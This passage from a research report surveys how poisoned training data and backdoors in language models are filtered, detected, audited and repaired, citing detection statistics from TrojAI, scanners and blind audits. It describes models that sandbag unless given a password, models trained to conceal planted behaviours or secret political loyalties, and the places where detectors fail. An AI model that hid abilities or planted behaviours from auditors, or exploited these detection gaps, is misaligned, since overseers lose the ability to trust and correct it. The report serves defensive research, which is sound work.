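An automatic filter checks every record, so it doesn't depend on the luck of the draw, but it produces false alarms. Imagine an excellent filter that catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, the number of false alarms is about:

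0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. In the vendor batch, the same filter would flag about 50 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, so about five in six flagged documents would be poisoned.

A million false alarms do little harm if the developer deletes every flagged document, because that removes only 0.1% of the corpus. The loss could matter more if the deleted documents were mostly about one subject, such as computer security. But nobody could investigate a million documents, so a developer might remove all the poison without learning that someone had attacked the corpus.

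Real filters can have much higher error rates. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested one filter that looked for unusually frequent words and another that asked a language model to flag suspicious themes. Both caught every poisoned example when a conspicuous nonsense word marked the poison, but on a clean dataset the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%. At the higher rate, a vendor batch of 50,000 examples would produce about 3,900 false alarms.

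Draganov and colleagues also found that a hidden preference could pass between model families and survive 11 data-level defences. A dataset that passes every filter may therefore still be unsafe.

Compute limits how good a filter can be. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as running a model of the same size on it. A filter model with a hundredth as many parameters as the main model would add about 0.3% to the compute needed for one training pass through the data, while a filter as large as the main model would add about a third. Developers therefore have good reason to use small filters on web data and save their best models and human reviewers for the much smaller post-training datasets.

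### Comparing suppliers and leaving one out

A developer can also test data by its effects on a model. It could train copies of one small model, each on a different vendor's medical answers, then ask every copy the same questions. If vendor A's copy answers questions about chest pain with advice to rest far more often than the other copies do, the developer has reason to inspect A's data more closely. This takes one small training run per vendor and the time to compare the results.

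The comparison can't reveal a fault that all four vendors share, as they might if their contractors used the same chatbot. Testing on a small model can also underestimate the danger. The attack on agents by Boisvert and colleagues, for example, worked far less often on the smallest model.

If a finished model behaves oddly, the developer can retrain it without one supplier's data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Testing eight suppliers one at a time takes eight training runs. If exactly one supplier is responsible, the developer can find it in three runs by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. Results vary between runs, so the developer may have to repeat each one.

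This method can fail if two vendors delivered the same bad examples, because leaving out either vendor's data may change nothing and the developer could wrongly clear both. Retraining is also far more practical for post-training data than for pretraining data, because each pretraining test would repeat the most expensive stage of training. Neither comparison nor retraining will expose a backdoor unless the test questions happen to contain its trigger.

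### Linking a model to its training data

Sometimes people know that data is bad but don't know whether a particular model learned from it. The developer may have lost its records, or an outsider may not trust them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines membership inference as estimating whether a particular example was part of a model's training data.

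The basic test for whether a model trained on a particular example measures how well the model predicts it, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than other text. But common phrases are easy to predict even for a model that did not train on them. Better tests compare the model's error on the example with that of a similar model that did not train on it.

These tests have often done little better than guessing on the pretraining text of large models, partly because the model may see each document only once among trillions of tokens. Some apparently accurate tests compared documents from before a model's training cut-off with documents written afterwards, so they could succeed just by recognising newer topics.

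A test of whether a model trained on a given record can be almost worthless for a single record and still be useful for a whole batch. Suppose it flags 55% of the records a model trained on and 50% of those it didn't. In a batch of 10,000 records, it would be expected to flag 5,500 if the model trained on them and 5,000 if it didn't, with a typical random error of only about 50 if the test's mistakes are independent. A vendor could make such a test possible by withholding a random tenth of each batch from all customers, so that an auditor could compare the delivered records with very similar ones that no model had trained on.

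Training-data attribution starts from a model's output and asks which training examples contributed to it. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. For an output measure f and an example z, the estimate is:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇f measures how the output changes with each of the model's parameters, ∇L(z) how the model's error on the example changes with them, and H how the slope of the total training error changes with them. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. Anthropic's researchers have done this for models with tens of billions of parameters, but checking every document in a full pretraining corpus would still take an enormous amount of computation.

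The estimate describes a small change near the finished model, and it can poorly predict what would happen if the developer removed the example and retrained. Backdoors are particularly difficult because if 250 documents plant one together, removing any single document may make almost no difference, so each could have a low score.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds. If a chatbot repeats a planted claim exactly, such a search could find the source. It would miss a paraphrase, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The search also requires access to the training data, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

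Models sometimes reproduce examples from their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,120 outputs from 12 small models in which they had planted the same backdoor. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than clean ones from the same dataset. Poisoned data can therefore leave evidence in a finished model, which the team used to build a scanner.

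### Scanning a finished model

The most extensive tests of backdoor detection came from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Evaluators ran research teams' detectors on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the programme settled on two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew.

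False positives were a persistent problem. A clean image model trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may use the grass to identify cows, and a detector can flag this accidental shortcut as a planted trigger. Detectors were also very sensitive to how a model had been trained, including its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

In one test round for language models, reliable backdoors were easier to find than unreliable ones. The reliable backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors perfectly separated the models that had them from clean ones. When the evaluators tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed only a slight decline, so the problem doesn't affect every detector.

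An attacker may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor. If it works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success.

TrojAI did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues consider detecting triggers in large language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

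The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 responses, some of which resemble training examples. It then looks for recurring strings and tests whether any of them makes the model behave unusually, so it doesn't have to search every possible input. The scanner needs the model's parameters but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

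The team tested it on 41 models that produced a fixed hostile phrase when they saw a trigger, and it identified 36. It also identified five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although 13 is a small number. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05

The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. The final step measured only two kinds of change, repeated fixed outputs and insecure code, so scanning for other behaviour would need other measures.

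Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's own outputs would reveal the poison, using a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and that output, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that use a model's internal calculations to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028". The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

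A detector's false-positive rate on one set of models may also not apply to another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's parameters with those of clean models. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's parameter changes removed both false alarms, but the threshold for one model family was based on a single clean example.

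*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a scanner with three possible verdicts. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the scanner missed one backdoor and had no false positives. If "suspicious" also counts, it caught all five backdoors but had a 100% false-positive rate. The scanner could help an investigator decide which models to examine first, but it couldn't certify a model as clean.

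Testers without access to the parameters can only study what a model writes. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts, and a trigger surfaced in 2.16% of rounds. Clean models produced false alarms in 2 of 1,185 rounds. At those average rates, a tester would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Over that many rounds, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Both false alarms came from the same model, so the rate for other models could be lower. One occurred when the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition.

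### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing which models are affected. The results depend heavily on what the auditors know at the start.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and a second team tried to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during testing. Two of the models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, which makes them similar to backdoored models. The other three performed normally, but the first team had given them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

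The auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging and knew which tests it might affect. They also had a weaker model they knew was honest. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

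Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could therefore use this method to remove sandbagging without being able to tell which models had it. The test covered only five models, all designed to mislead, so the results don't give a general error rate.

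In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify behaviours planted in other models. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. They told the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behaviour and gave it ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

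Tools for inspecting the models' internal calculations helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from descriptions were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, which are closer to what an annotation vendor supplies. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. A stronger auditing model might do considerably better, but a stronger target might also be better at concealment.

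The audits by Lamerton and Roger are the clearest evidence that auditors' prior knowledge matters. Their models had a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. Auditors using five standard prompting methods never found it when they knew only that a model might have a hidden loyalty, and telling them the circumstances that activated it didn't help. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, individual methods succeeded 0% to 17% of the time, and untrained models produced no confirmed false positives.

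When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it elicited the behaviour from the trained models in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so the auditor needed a clean model for comparison. An auditor that knew neither the politician nor the circumstances could try every combination, but testing 100 politicians in 50 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

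In tests by Draganov and colleagues, direct questions worked much better on a preference that was always present than on one that appeared only after a trigger. When they asked models about their favourite things, a judge noticed something wrong in every test of a model with an always-present preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model.

| Test | What the testers had or knew | Planted behaviour found | False alarms on clean models |
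|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Parameters, but not the trigger or behaviour | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 |
| Tanveer | Parameters | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 17, though all were "suspicious" |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | The type of behaviour and an honest model | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat access, ten guesses and certainty that a behaviour was present | 35.5% of attempts | Not tested |
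| Lamerton and Roger | Chat access and the favoured politician | 0–17%, depending on method and model | 0% |

The scanners scored best, but they looked for simpler behaviour than the auditors did. A scanner that does well against a fixed phrase may still miss a model that favours somebody only in unusual circumstances.

### What each party could detect

Only the vendor can see which account entered a ranking, how long the worker took and what the answer looked like before review. If a doctor ranked the worse answer higher in 50 unusual cases, the vendor can ask why and check that account's other work. It can also test a batch before delivery by training a small open model on it. However, it can't know how the batch will interact with other suppliers' data or whether its effects will outlast the customer's later training.

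The developer can search all the data, scan the model and retrain it without a suspect batch. Searching the data first appears to be better when the tampering is visible. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found poison in even their most diluted dataset. Standard prompting of the models trained on diluted data succeeded no more than 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew which politician the models favoured. The developer knows least about what happened before delivery, since it may see only a final ranking and a batch number.

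An outside auditor with chat access can detect a broad bias by asking enough questions on the right subject. Finding a backdoor usually requires more luck or more information. An auditor with access to the parameters can scan them, and one with permission to train the model can run the kind of test that helped the UK auditors. But an auditor who finds a problem without having the training data will struggle to say which supplier caused it.

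Outside auditors have the advantage of being able to compare models from several developers. If three companies' models all write the same unusual security hole when given the same phrase, the auditor has good reason to suspect a shared supplier. Each company on its own might assume it had caused the fault. The auditor would still need the developers' records to rule out other explanations, such as similar mistakes in public code.

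### Repair after discovery

If a developer learns that a vendor's examples taught its coding model to add a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears, the quickest response is to block the phrase. This may not be enough, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or incomplete triggers often worked too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

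The most dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the bad data entered and repeat the later training without that data. This may be practical if the data entered near the end of post-training, but the developer may have to repeat most of the work if it was in the pretraining data. The developer also needs to have kept a suitable checkpoint and to know every affected batch.

Further training is cheaper, and it can work well when the developer knows the trigger and can write training examples to counter it. For unknown backdoors, Lin (2026) describes Locphylax, a method that adds backdoors with known triggers. This causes the model to represent the known and unknown backdoors in similar ways, so training it to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. Across several benchmarks, the method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and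 changed ordinary accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

A 4.41% success rate still leaves a risk if an attacker can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0441)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

TrojAI's results also suggest that a partial repair could leave a backdoor that still works occasionally and is harder to find, since some detectors did much worse on unreliable backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training a model against attempts to provoke its backdoor made the backdoor harder to detect.

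Developers can also try to disable the part of a model that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared in the input. Removing certain internal features suppressed the switch. But some features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not control the model's output, so finding the features that detect a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet guarantee that a repair has removed a backdoor completely.

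Other models may need repair besides the developer's own. If other models have trained on its outputs, their developers have to test them separately. If the developer published its model's parameters, it can release a corrected version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Because detection and repair are both unreliable, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control. This means monitoring deployed models and blocking harmful actions without having to prove the model is sound. A company could block a coding model from contacting unknown servers, which would stop a backdoor from sending data to them even if nobody had found the trigger. It could also require a separate security check before the model's code is used, preferably by a model that doesn't share the coding model's suppliers.
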